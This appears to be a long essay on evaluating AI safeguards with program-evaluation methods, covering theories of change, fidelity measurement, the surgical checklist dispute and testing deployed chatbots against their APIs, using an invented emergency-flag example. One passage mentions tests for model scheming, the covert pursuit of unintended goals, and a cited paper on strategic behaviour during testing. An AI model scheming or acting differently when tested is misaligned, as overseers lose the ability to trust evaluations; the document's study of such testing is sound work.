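Some programs are too poorly defined to evaluate. Joseph Wholey, whose work on the problem dates from the 1970s, proposed a check called an evaluability assessment. Before any formal study, evaluators examine how the program's inputs are supposed to lead to its goals and judge whether the program has a reasonable chance of reaching them. They read the program's documents, interview its managers and staff, and compare the documents with the work they observe. They often conclude that the program needs changes before anyone studies it.

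Someone assessing the emergency-flag safeguard would find some of its terms vague. "In time" might mean minutes for a suspected stroke and hours for a worsening infection. "Acts" might cover a phone call, a text message or a note in a file. The assessor would also ask whether the system records when the nurse opens each flag. If it doesn't, nobody can measure whether reviews are timely, and the company should start recording those times before paying for a study.

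Holmes and colleagues' procedure, context specification, serves some of the same purposes and produces a document called a Context Brief. In their hiring example, the employer is a railway company, and the brief describes who is involved, where they make decisions, and what pressures they work under. It also lists "linking mechanisms", which are plausible routes from the software's behaviour to a real result. One is the recruiters' reliance on the ranking. Another is that the software may select for skills that have little to do with managing disruption on the railway.

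The most useful part of the brief may be its list of unanswered questions, including how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records it when they do. Holmes and colleagues sort these questions into those a computer test can answer and those that require someone to watch the software in use. The procedure depends on good internal documents and skilled staff, and Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations have neither. They have not yet shown how it performs under a real organisation's deadlines and budget.

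An evaluability assessment of safety testing itself would turn up similar gaps, such as the unpublished framework for the voluntary American tests.

### Advice for evaluators of AI

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) already makes a theory of change a key first step in any evaluation of AI in central government and public services. Evaluators should write down how they expect the system to produce results, what they are assuming, how strong the evidence for each assumption is, and what harm the system might do. Officials expect this to be harder for AI than for most programs because developers can't always explain a system's decisions, the public's reactions are difficult to predict, and there are few earlier studies.

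Safety testers could easily borrow two of the guidance's suggestions. One is the "pre-mortem", a meeting in which participants assume that the project has failed and propose plausible reasons. The other is to use red-team results as early evidence about what the system is likely to produce and where it might go wrong. The guidance does not cover technical benchmarks, though it calls that kind of testing crucial. In a theory of change, benchmark scores are evidence about only one link in the causal chain.

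One of the guidance's four invented cases closely resembles the emergency-flag example. Patients with a chronic lung disease wear a device that records signs such as blood oxygen. When the software detects that a patient may be about to get worse, it alerts their family doctor, who can contact them with advice. The invented evaluators compare patients at practices that joined a pilot with similar patients elsewhere, and estimate that the system reduced hospital admissions for the disease by 10%.

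The officials' theory of change goes straight from the alert to preventive treatment, with no step in which the doctor reads the alert or reaches the patient. Their data cover flare-ups, hospital admissions, and the characteristics of patients, practices and local areas. The officials say they simplified the diagram, and the gap doesn't matter in an example where the system works. But if admissions hadn't fallen, the evaluators couldn't have told whether the software, the doctors or the treatment was at fault.

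*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that every evaluation of AI in real use begin with a theory of change that evaluators draw up with the people involved.

### The theory of the test itself

People also expect safety tests to reduce harm, so a test needs its own theory of change. In that theory, the tester gets a result and reports it. Someone with authority then makes a decision because of the report, the decision changes how the system is deployed, and fewer people come to harm.

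Suppose a tester finds that nurses review one flag in five too late, mostly at night. The report goes to the manager who sets the nurses' hours, and she adds a night nurse. The share of flags reviewed in time rises to 0.95, and about 64 more people in every 1,000 emergencies get care. If the report had gone only to the software's developer, who can't hire nurses, the finding would have helped nobody, even though it was accurate.

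In *Theories of Change in Reality*, Bob Williams asks why evaluators demand a theory of change for every program but almost never write one for their own evaluations. He suspects that some evaluators feel they have no control over how people use their findings, and that some clients would rather not reveal their plans. At his first meeting with the main people involved, he asks what they would like to be able to do or see as a result of the evaluation, and why they can't do or see it now. A safety tester could ask a developer both questions before running any tests.

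In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Richard Ngo (2024) complains that much work on safety tests follows a familiar bad argument: "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." He wants a test to measure something scientists can study rigorously, register large changes in ability instead of a single threshold, concern a clearly worrying capability, and prompt a useful response. He often sees proposals that meet none of these criteria. If testers don't know what action a result should lead to, he thinks their time is often better spent working that out. He also expects new model releases, demonstrations and alarming incidents to drive action more than tests do.

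In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Harry Mayne in effect offers a reply by naming an action. In his account, tests first establish which threats exist by showing that a model can do something harmful. Researchers then estimate how severe each threat is from how often the behaviour would occur in realistic use and how much damage it would do. Finally, money and researchers move to the threats where they will do the most good.

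A bad test misdirects resources. Mayne gives the example of a test for scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers didn't intend. If the test can't distinguish scheming from following instructions, funders may spend too much on scheming and too little on something else. He grants that frightening demonstrations probably attract more resources than they misdirect, but he thinks they also risk the field's credibility, and that low-quality tests make it harder to measure progress.

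This only partly answers Ngo. Mayne's chain leads to decisions about research funding, which might reduce harm years later, but a company deciding whether to launch a product next month needs a shorter chain. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) sets one out. Evaluators turn a list of risks into requirements, including what must always hold, at which stage of the work, and with what threshold. They run repeated tests under fixed conditions and record failure rates for each stage. The results inform whether to deploy or block the system, change how much it may do unsupervised, send cases to a human reviewer, or undo a recent change.

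Setting the threshold before the test is the most valuable part because it stops people from choosing a standard that the result happens to meet. But this chain ends with the decision, so somebody still has to check that the deployment changed and that the change helped. Schwartz and colleagues also propose judging the whole effort by estimating what would have happened without the evaluation. If the manager had already planned to hire a night nurse, the tester deserves no credit for the 64 people. How often decision-makers use results is a separate problem that depends largely on their incentives.

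### Safety cases and hazard analysis

Safety engineers have their own ways of connecting evidence to harm, and some AI developers already use them. One is the safety case, which *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) defines as a structured rationale for confidence that an AI system is unlikely to cause an unacceptable harm. To build one, a developer makes a claim about safety, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

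A safety case requires a team to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a reviewer can disagree. With only a theory of change, a team could draw the emergency-flag chain and calculate 33.9% without making that argument. A theory of change does help a team examine the claims that support a safety case. For example, it can split "a nurse reviews every flag" into separate claims that the nurse reads the flag in time, acts on it, and persuades the user. Evaluators can keep measuring these steps after launch, when the nurse's workload may have doubled.

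Hazard analysis begins with the ways a system could become dangerous. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) draws on system safety engineering to apply this approach to AI. A hazard here is a system state that could lead to harm. People use measurements as feedback so they can step in when part of the system drifts out of acceptable bounds.

One hazard for the chatbot is that a flag goes unopened at three in the morning, which the five-step chain already covers. Another is that a user believes a nurse is watching the conversation and so doesn't call an ambulance. The chain omits this second hazard because it lists only the ways the safeguard helps. The UK officials include a similar risk in their lung-disease case, where patients and staff might trust the system so much that they neglect medication or other precautions.

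Hazard analysis also encourages people to set a limit for each indicator. Before making its detector more sensitive, the company could decide to reverse the change if timely review falls below 0.77. For a safeguard that relies on people, it makes sense to draw the chain and search it for hazards before writing the safety case, which needs the results of both.

### Diagrams that nobody uses

Many evaluators are tired of theories of change, with reason. Perrin has reviewed many evaluation plans and reports for governments and international agencies, and he finds that the vast majority of the theories in them added nothing. Some are mentioned once or twice in a report but play no part in the study. Others are too complicated for anyone to follow. The most harmful become fixed lists of inputs, outputs and targets that hold staff to outdated expectations.

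Weiss had seen much of this in 1997, when she and a student inspected about thirty studies with some connection to a program's theory and found that many hadn't collected data on the theory's most important parts. By 2007 Rogers thought evaluators were using their theories more, but often just to check whether what each box in the diagram described had happened. Many of the diagrams were a row of about five boxes joined by unlabelled arrows. Rogers quotes a harsher critic, Daniel Stufflebeam, who argued in 2001 that the approach had little to recommend it because doing it properly was usually not feasible.

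The emergency-flag chain can be criticized as too linear, because in a real clinic later steps would affect earlier ones. A nurse who has made many pointless calls may hesitate to make another, and a user who once received a needless call may ignore the next. The five probabilities would then change over time, and last year's 33.9% would no longer describe the safeguard.

John Mayne, a Canadian specialist in public-sector performance, developed contribution analysis partly to deal with such problems. It suits programs that can't practically run an experiment. In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), he describes six steps:

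1. Decide what question about cause and effect needs an answer, and how much certainty the decision requires.
2. Write the theory of change, with the assumptions and risks at each link and the other influences on the outcome.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" about what the program did, and find its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence where the story is weak.
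6. Revise the story.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* draws the steps as a loop, in which the sixth leads back to the second and fourth, so evaluators can add the nurse's growing fatigue to the theory when they discover it. Mayne also wanted theories that people could use. The criteria he published in 2019, which appear in BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne*, include whether a theory is understandable and has a reasonable number of results.

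Another invented case in the UK guidance illustrates the method. A government replaces the old chatbot on its website with one based on a language model. Users become more satisfied and make fewer calls to the help centre, but staff had also overhauled the site two months earlier, so the evaluators check both explanations. Satisfaction rose slightly after the overhaul and more sharply after the new chatbot was introduced, and users returned to the chatbot more often than before. They conclude that the chatbot contributed and that the overhaul probably helped too.

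That conclusion is reasonable but far from certain, because the benefits of the overhaul may have taken more than two months to appear. Some of the indicators are also ambiguous. Longer conversations might mean that people find the chatbot useful, or that it keeps failing to answer them. Contribution analysis can make it more credible that a program helped, but unlike a good experiment, it can't measure how much.

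Mayne allowed for different levels of effort. At the lowest level, an evaluator confirms only that the program delivered its outputs and relies on earlier research for the rest. This works for vaccination, because researchers have already shown that vaccines produce immunity. Companies that count flags and assume harm has fallen reason the same way, but without the earlier research. They would need at least Mayne's next level, which requires evidence that the people the program deals with directly, such as the nurse and the user, responded as expected.

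Contribution analysis could also help with the theory of the test. In *Theories of Change in Reality*, Thomas Delahais describes an evaluation of how two research centres had influenced forestry in the Congo Basin. Everyone involved agreed that research wasn't the main cause of change, so the evaluators began with timber companies, governments and donors. They worked out what had changed logging practices, and only then looked for where research had played a part. An evaluator of AI safety tests could likewise start with a company's release decisions and everything that shapes them, such as competition, cost and customers' demands, before asking what the tests contributed.

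No method can make busy people look at a theory of change diagram. Oldenbeuving suggests copying the diagram's assumptions into the list of risks that managers already review, since an assumption that stops being true is a risk to the program. Perrin wants evaluators to ask who will use the theory before they draw it, and to skip it if nobody will.

Weiss suggested that evaluators could use less theory by testing only the one or two assumptions that matter most, choosing doubtful ones that many programs share. One of her examples is the assumption that a short training course can change how teachers have taught for years. Similarly, many AI safeguards assume that a person who receives a flag will read it in time and act on it. If evaluators measured those two steps in fifty deployments, the next company to build such a safeguard could replace the invented 0.80 and 0.75 with measured rates.

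## Measuring fidelity, or whether a safeguard was delivered as designed

To measure those rates, an evaluator has to study fidelity, the degree to which staff deliver something as designed. For decades, few evaluators did so. *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) cites a review of 162 mental health prevention studies published between 1980 and 1994. Only 39 described any steps to document delivery, and only 13 of those examined whether delivery affected the results.

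### Five dimensions and how they fit together

Researchers usually divide fidelity into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | In the emergency-flag example |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Whether staff deliver the parts the design calls for | The nurse opens the flag, contacts the user and urges them to seek care |
| Dose | How much they deliver, how often and for how long | How many times the nurse calls a user who doesn't answer |
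| Quality of delivery | How well they do it | Whether the nurse explains the danger clearly |
| Responsiveness | How far participants engage | Whether the user listens and asks questions |
| Differentiation | Which features set the program apart and make it work | Whether the nurse's call adds anything to an automatic warning |

Some researchers thought that measuring any one of these was enough, while others wanted all five. Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, argued that the five play different roles. In their framework, measuring fidelity means measuring adherence, which includes dose. Adherence is whether the right content reached the right people, as often and for as long as the designers intended. Quality of delivery and responsiveness influence adherence, because a program is less likely to be delivered in full if staff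 deliver it badly or participants are bored. Carroll and colleagues add two more influences, the program's complexity and the help staff receive, such as manuals, training and feedback. They treat differentiation, or working out which components are essential, as a separate task.

They proposed the framework for others to test, but parts of it already had some support. In one study they cite, family doctors were, by their own report, almost twice as likely to follow detailed, clear recommendations as vague ones. In another, the designers of an exercise program for women with hip fractures watched the trainers and told them when they strayed from the program, which raised fidelity to a high level.

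The framework also includes coverage, the share of the intended people who receive the program. A company that reports "100% of flags reviewed" has measured adherence only among the people its software flagged and left out the third of emergencies that never produce a flag.

### Building a fidelity scale

*Developing quality fidelity and engagement measures for complex health interventions* (Walton, Spector and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for building such measures, developed on a program for people with mild dementia. The researchers reviewed existing measures, then used the program's manual to list the components that staff had to deliver. They turned the list into checklists on which a rater marks each component as done, done to some extent, or not done, with guidelines and examples for each answer. After colleagues and future users commented, two researchers independently scored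 the same session transcripts. The researchers discussed every disagreement and rewrote the guidelines. The method calls for repeating the scoring and revision until agreement reaches a chosen threshold.

The criteria should describe things a rater can see. *Fidelity monitoring in complex interventions* gives an example from a classroom program with a mascot called Windy Wise. A lesson scores 1 if nobody mentions or sees the mascot, 2 if the teacher mentions it but doesn't use it, and 3 if the teacher uses it once or twice and it is present for the class chant. A score of 4 requires the mascot to be integral and the teacher enthusiastic, which leaves more room for opinion.

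Raters rarely have time to score everything, so they need a sample that staff can't prepare for. In *An Intervention for Sensory Difficulties in Children with Autism*, researchers filmed every therapy session and rated a random 10% of them (51 sessions). The average score was 90 out of 100, above the pass mark of 80, but one session scored 53. Therapists whose sessions scored below the pass mark received more training.

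A total fidelity score can hide a serious failure. A widely used fidelity scale for programs that help people with mental illness find jobs has 25 items, each scored from 1 to 5. Independent reviewers score the items using interviews, case records and direct observation, as *Protocol for a multi-centre, definitive randomised controlled trial* describes. A total of 115 or more counts as exemplary, according to *Implementation of a novel return-to-work approach for persons with affective disorders*. A program that left out an essential practice entirely would score 1 on that item, but it could still total 121 and be rated exemplary.

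High agreement between raters can also arise by chance. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, Smitmanis Lyle, Björkdahl and colleagues (2026) used Walton's steps to build a checklist for a Swedish scheme that lets psychiatric patients admit themselves to hospital. Eight raters without special training answered yes-or-no questions about extracts from medical records, and agreed on 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the item. But two raters who each ticked "yes" at random for 95% of records would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it is undefined when every answer to an item is the same, as happened with some items here. The checklist also measures what staff wrote down, so Smitmanis Lyle and colleagues recommend using other methods alongside it.

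An evaluator of the emergency-flag safeguard could start with two components, timely review and action. A review is timely if the system log shows that the nurse opened the flag within a set number of minutes. She has acted on the flag if a call recording shows that she reached the user and told them to seek care. Suppose the evaluator checks 200 flags on true emergencies and finds that nurses reviewed 160 in time and acted on 120 of those (all numbers in this example are invented). Nurses completed the first step for 80% of all flags and the second for 75% of those reviewed in time. These rates average about 78%, but fidelity is 60% because only 120 of the 200 users received both steps.

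### What weak delivery does to a trial

Weak delivery makes a safeguard's effect smaller and much harder to detect. If staff deliver a share *f* of a program, and the undelivered rest has no effect, then

measured effect = *f* × full effect

Random error in a trial shrinks only with the square root of the number of people in it. To detect an effect half as large, researchers must halve the error, which takes four times as many people. If the effect shrinks to a fraction *f* of its original size, the required sample grows by a factor of roughly 1/*f*².

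Suppose that without the safeguard, 40% of people with emergencies would miss timely care. If nurses reviewed and acted on every flag, only three of the five steps could fail, and the safeguard would succeed in 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.85, or 56.5%, of emergencies. Assuming this rate also holds among people who would otherwise miss care, the share missing care would fall from 40% to 17.4%. With the actual *f* of 0.6, it would fall only to 26.4%.

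A standard formula gives the number of emergencies a trial needs in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who miss care without the safeguard, and p₂ is the share who miss it with the safeguard. The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% significance level (a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real).

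| | Full delivery | Actual delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Miss care without the safeguard | 40% | 40% |
| Miss care with the safeguard | 17.4% | 26.4% |
| Difference | 22.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Emergencies needed per group | 59 | 186 |

The rule of thumb gives 59 ÷ 0.6², or 164. The true figure is a little higher because outcomes vary more as the rate gets closer to 50%. A company that planned for full delivery and studied only 59 emergencies per group would have about a 35% chance of detecting the safeguard's actual effect, so it would probably conclude that calls from nurses don't work.

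The formula can mislead if partial delivery has an effect of its own. A late call may still help some people, and a user waiting for a nurse to ring may put off calling an ambulance. If people in the comparison group receive a share *c* of the same help from another source, the measured effect falls to (*f* − *c*) times the full effect. With *f* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.1, the trial would need about four times as many people as one with full delivery and a comparison group that receives none of the help.

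### How much delivery changes results in practice

Durlak and DuPre gathered evidence on 542 interventions, mostly programs to prevent drug use, violence and other problems among young people. Most of the evidence came from five meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Effects here are differences between groups in standard deviations, and an effect of 0.2 is fairly small.

Among 59 studies of mentoring, programs that monitored their own delivery had an average effect of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring. Whole-school anti-bullying programs that monitored delivery had about twice the effect of those that did not. Across 143 drug prevention studies, well-delivered programs had effects 0.34 larger than poorly delivered ones.

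Across 46 drug prevention programs, the average effect was 0.02, which is practically nothing. In 21 of them, young people in the comparison group used fewer drugs than the participants. The analysts then used a statistical model to estimate the effects if every program had been delivered consistently and intensively and the comparison groups had received no other help. The estimated average rose to 0.24, and only one program still appeared to do harm.

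The projected gain of 0.22 is a better guide than Durlak and DuPre's statement that the programs would have been 12 times more effective, because dividing by a number so close to zero makes even a small improvement look large. But nobody has observed that gain. The other comparisons have a different weakness, since organisations that monitor delivery probably also have more money, better managers and keener staff. The evidence makes it very likely that delivery matters, but doesn't show that improving delivery at a given site would triple its results.

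### The surgical checklist

The best-known argument about fidelity is among surgeons, over a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, tried it out in 2007 and 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

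Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

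Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, thought the likely reason was that the checklist "was not actually used". Ontario's hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Leape pointed to a British study in which observers found 55% compliance with the checks before surgery and 9% with the checks after it. He also thought three months was too short to see an effect.

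Interviews support his suspicion about the reporting. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. Urbach worked on this study too. Most of the clinicians invited didn't take part, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

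The dilution formula shows how poor delivery would have to be to explain Ontario's result. The death rate fell by 47% in the eight hospitals and by 8% in Ontario. If the checklist works equally well everywhere, Ontario's hospitals must have delivered about 18% as much of it as the eight hospitals did. Ontario's result is also statistically compatible with a fall of up to about 20%, which would raise the delivery figure to 43%. Both figures are low for hospitals that claimed near-perfect compliance, but they are possible given what the British study found.

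In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues noted that few of their critics had considered another explanation, that the checklist might not work as well as the first study suggested. Halving deaths was a larger benefit than anyone would expect from the checklist's separate parts. North American hospitals had also been marking surgical sites, confirming patients' identities and monitoring oxygen for years. In the formula, *c* was already high before hospitals adopted the checklist, so even perfect delivery would have added little.

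The checklist's reputation rests on a study by Haynes and colleagues, whose own measurements of fidelity complicate both accounts. They tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the first cut. After the checklist was introduced, teams performed each step for between 63% and 97% of the patients who needed it, but performed all six for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2% before.

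At one of the eight hospitals, the share of patients given timely antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as the theory predicts. At another, teams already performed all six steps for 94% of patients and continued to do so, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something else must have changed there, perhaps teamwork, which the researchers couldn't measure, or perhaps something unrelated to the checklist. Reactivity could also have played a part, since every team knew that the study was happening, although Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results.

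Leape's point about time is his weakest. The eight hospitals began collecting their results in the first week of checklist use, while Urbach and colleagues waited three months before they started counting and found similar results with longer and shorter periods.

Later research hasn't settled whether surgical checklists reduce deaths. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports a 62% reduction in deaths with a checklist for heart surgery. It also cites an Australian study that found a 23% reduction and an Italian study that found fewer deaths within 90 days but no difference within 30.

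As I read the dispute, Ontario had a compliance figure for every hospital, but staff supplied it themselves, so nobody could use it to tell whether the checklist had failed or teams had skipped it. I would read such a dispute the same way for any safeguard.

### Counting everyone, or only those who got the full treatment

When staff deliver a safeguard inconsistently, evaluators may want to study only the cases where staff did everything right, which is called a per-protocol analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis instead compares everyone assigned to receive the safeguard with everyone assigned to go without it, whatever the staff did.

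Per-protocol results are often wrong because the people who receive full delivery differ from those who don't. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a completed checklist had 0.23 times the odds of dying, those with a partly completed one had 1.16 times the odds, and those with none had 1.57 times. Leaving the form blank is unlikely to have made surgery more dangerous than it was before the form existed. Teams skip the checklist most often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die. Counting only completed checklists excludes those patients, which makes the checklist look more effective than it is.

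The same thing could happen with the nurse. Suppose her calls have no effect, and 40% of the 200 flagged users miss timely care, as they would without her. Many of the 80 users she doesn't contact are too ill to answer the phone, and 55% of the 80 miss care. Of the 120 she does contact, 30% miss care. A per-protocol analysis would compare that 30% with the 40% in the comparison group and wrongly show that her calls reduced missed care by 10 percentage points. An intention-to-treat analysis would include all 200 users and correctly show no effect.

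Comparisons between well-run and badly run sites have a similar problem. *The Effects of Implementation Quality* reports that pupils in schools that delivered a well-being program well had less stress and depression than pupils in comparison schools, but pupils in schools that delivered it badly did not. The schools that delivered it well may have been better schools anyway.

Intention-to-treat analysis can make a good program look useless when few people receive it. *The "Haves, Have Some, and Have Nots"* describes a violence prevention trial across 37 school districts that found no effect by intention-to-treat. When the researchers accounted for whether families had taken part in the family program, they did find effects on aggression. Families who take part may differ from those who don't, so a result like this needs to be interpreted carefully.

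A safer way to estimate the effect of full delivery is to keep the intention-to-treat comparison and divide the result by *f*. In the emergency-flag example, dividing 13.6 points by 0.6 gives back the full effect of 22.6 points. This works if undelivered calls have no effect and the users the nurse missed would have responded like those she reached. If the missed users would have responded differently, the estimate applies only to the kind of user she reaches.

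A company deciding whether to launch a safeguard should use the intention-to-treat result, because its users will get the safeguard as staff actually deliver it. AI developers should be especially wary of success rates that leave out the hours when a filter was down or a review queue was full.

### The tested system and the deployed one

A safety score applies to one configuration of a model, that is, its version, standing instructions, tools and filters. Fidelity here means that users get the configuration the testers examined. Fidelity is in doubt when testers use a developer interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to the model.

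Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, measured the difference for ChatGPT. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. They put each question to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, through the API and through the public chat website, with web search on and off. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 4,812 responses. These are the shares of correct answers:

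| Benchmark | API, no search | Website, no search | API, with search | Website, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, the website scored slightly lower than the API on both benchmarks. Turning on search lowered every score, and on SafetyBench the API's score fell so much that the website scored higher. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the website's score by subtracting a few points from the API's.

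Repeating the questions let the researchers separate the effect of the interface from the model's ordinary randomness. On SafetyBench without search, two runs through the API gave different answers 4.3% of the time, and two runs through the website 8.2% of the time. A run through the API and a run through the website differed 10.3% of the time. The interface matters, but much of this disagreement would have occurred even with a single interface. The difference in sources was clearer. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited in answers to a typical question appeared through both interfaces.

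Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if someone can get past it by asking again. That may be right, but their evidence is thin, since the model declined to answer only six times in the study. They also tested only one company's model, with single questions and without logging in, so the results don't show how large the gap is for long conversations or for tests of dangerous capabilities.

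Testers could treat this as an ordinary fidelity check. They would list the settings that define the tested system, confirm each one in the product, and rerun a random sample of the test through the product several times. If the new scores differ from the original ones by more than they differ from each other, the original result doesn't describe what users get. Testers would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model or its instructions.

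### Human review

Human review is the part of a safeguard most like a surgical checklist, because the person who does the work often also records that it was done. A nurse who clicks "reviewed" on forty flags in two minutes will still have a complete record. Kasneci and Kasneci warned about this kind of review in name only.

The evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's own report. System logs record when she opened a flag, how long she spent on it, and whether she looked at the conversation. Two raters can listen to a random sample of her calls and score them against written criteria. The evaluator could also add staged flags with known answers, some realistic emergencies and some false alarms, and count how many she judges correctly. Staged flags should arrive at both busy and quiet times, and staff should know that the company uses them but not which ones they are.

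Logs are easy to collect and cover every flag, but they measure adherence and reveal little about quality. Recordings show quality but take time to score. Staged flags test the nurse's judgement but take attention away from real patients, so only a few can be used.

A dose target can also backfire. If the company requires nurses to open every flag within five minutes, they may open them all at once and read them later. It therefore makes sense to score the review together with the action that should follow it.

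### The tests that companies promise

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, documents in which they say which dangerous abilities they will test for, when, and what they will do about the results. A framework is a design, so an evaluator can measure whether the company delivered it. A checklist for an invented framework might look like this:

| Promise | Counts as kept if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
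| Test for help with biological weapons before release | Testers finished before the release date, on the version that the company released | Dated logs that name the model version |
| Make a serious attempt to bring out the ability | Testers spent the promised hours and used the promised tools | Work records and test settings |
| Use the results in the release decision | The person who approved the release had the report beforehand | Minutes of the meeting |
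| Add safeguards if the model crosses a threshold | The safeguards were running in the product at release | An independent test of the product |

The model version matters because developers keep training models until shortly before release, and a test of an earlier version may not describe the final one. The row on effort concerns dose. A company could truthfully report that it had run a test even if its staff spent only an afternoon on it and its framework implied several weeks.

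Raters can't reliably score vague commitments. If a framework commits the company to "appropriate" testing at "regular" intervals, two raters will disagree about whether the company did it, and training them won't resolve the disagreement. Another reason to be precise is that Carroll and colleagues found people follow specific instructions more closely.

Rating a company from its published reports alone is similar to the Swedish chart review. Outside raters can check whether the company reported running a test, and a missing report is informative. But they can't confirm from a report that the test was run as designed, and Ontario's hospitals also reported near-perfect compliance. A stronger check would give independent reviewers a random sample of the underlying logs and let them interview the testers, as reviewers of employment programs do.

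Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that a framework makes anyone safer, because a company can faithfully run a test that measures the wrong thing (a theory failure).

### When staff change the design

People who run programs often have good reasons to depart from the plan, so not every departure that a fidelity measurement finds is a fault. Some evaluators think that the most successful programs adapt to local needs. Others reply that supporters of adaptation have exaggerated its benefits. Carroll and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that staff may change anything except the essential components, and should deliver the whole program if nobody knows which components those are.

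The checklist studies show why fidelity is hard to measure. The eight successful hospitals translated the checklist where necessary and adjusted it to fit their routines, so adaptation alone can't explain Ontario's result. Urbach and colleagues also found that it made little difference which version of the checklist an Ontario hospital used. But Gagliardi and colleagues heard that some teams had rearranged the checks so that staff no longer had to be in the room together. That change removed the part that mattered if the checklist works by getting surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists to talk, but it did little harm if the checklist works by making sure patients get antibiotics.

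Sometimes a fidelity scale has to change to suit the setting. *Predictive Association of Low- and High-Fidelity Supported Employment Programs with Multiple Outcomes* describes how researchers rewrote parts of the 25-item employment scale for Japan, which has no community mental health centres for job advisers to work with. Without these changes, every Japanese program would have lost points for something it couldn't do. As a result, a Japanese score and a British one no longer mean quite the same thing.

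Durlak and DuPre suggest measuring adaptation as well. An evaluator would record each change, who made it and when, instead of only lowering the fidelity score. In the emergency-flag example, one clinic might have a receptionist open the flags and pass them to the nurse, and another might replace the nurse's call with a text message. The first change affects who does the work, and the evaluator can check whether flags still reach the nurse in time. Whether the text message removes an essential component depends on why users respond to a call.

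Nobody can tell from the design whether the call is essential. Carroll and colleagues recommend identifying essential components by comparing results across versions of a program with different parts. A company with several clinics could do this by randomly assigning users to get a call or a text and counting how many in each group arrive at hospital. Until it has done so, keeping the call is the cautious choice.

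## Process evaluation of what happens after the model answers

The fidelity score of 60% in the emergency-flag example shows that 80 of 200 users with real emergencies missed a timely review or a call from the nurse, but it doesn't show why. A process evaluation can show whether the nurse was off duty, overloaded or unconvinced by the flag, and each problem needs a different fix.

Health researchers often plan process evaluations using guidance that the Medical Research Council, a UK public funder, published in 2015. The guidance covers implementation, mechanisms of impact and context. Implementation is what staff delivered and how, including fidelity to the plan, training, resources and any changes they made. Mechanisms of impact are the ways people respond to a program and how those responses produce results, including unintended ones. Context is anything outside the program that helps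 or hinders it.

A problem in one part can cause problems in the others. Suppose a region is short of nurses (context). The few on duty open flags late and rush their calls (implementation), and users who get a hurried call don't take it seriously (mechanism). An evaluator who interviewed only the users might conclude that people distrust nurses and miss the staffing shortage.

Researchers have also drawn up lists of what to look at. Four are well known:

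| Framework | What it lists | A question for the emergency-flag example |
|---|---|---|
| CFIR (Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research) | The intervention, the world outside the organisation, conditions inside it, the people involved, and how they introduce the intervention | Does the clinic give the nurse time to answer flags? |
| RE-AIM | Reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation, maintenance | Do nurses still open flags promptly a year after launch? |
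| NASSS (Non-adoption, Abandonment, Scale-up, Spread, Sustainability) | The medical condition, technology, value, adopters, organisation, wider context, adaptation over time | Who pays for the nurse, and who benefits? |
| Proctor's implementation outcomes | Acceptability, adoption, appropriateness, feasibility, fidelity, cost, penetration (how far use spreads within an organisation), sustainability | Can one nurse handle this many flags? |

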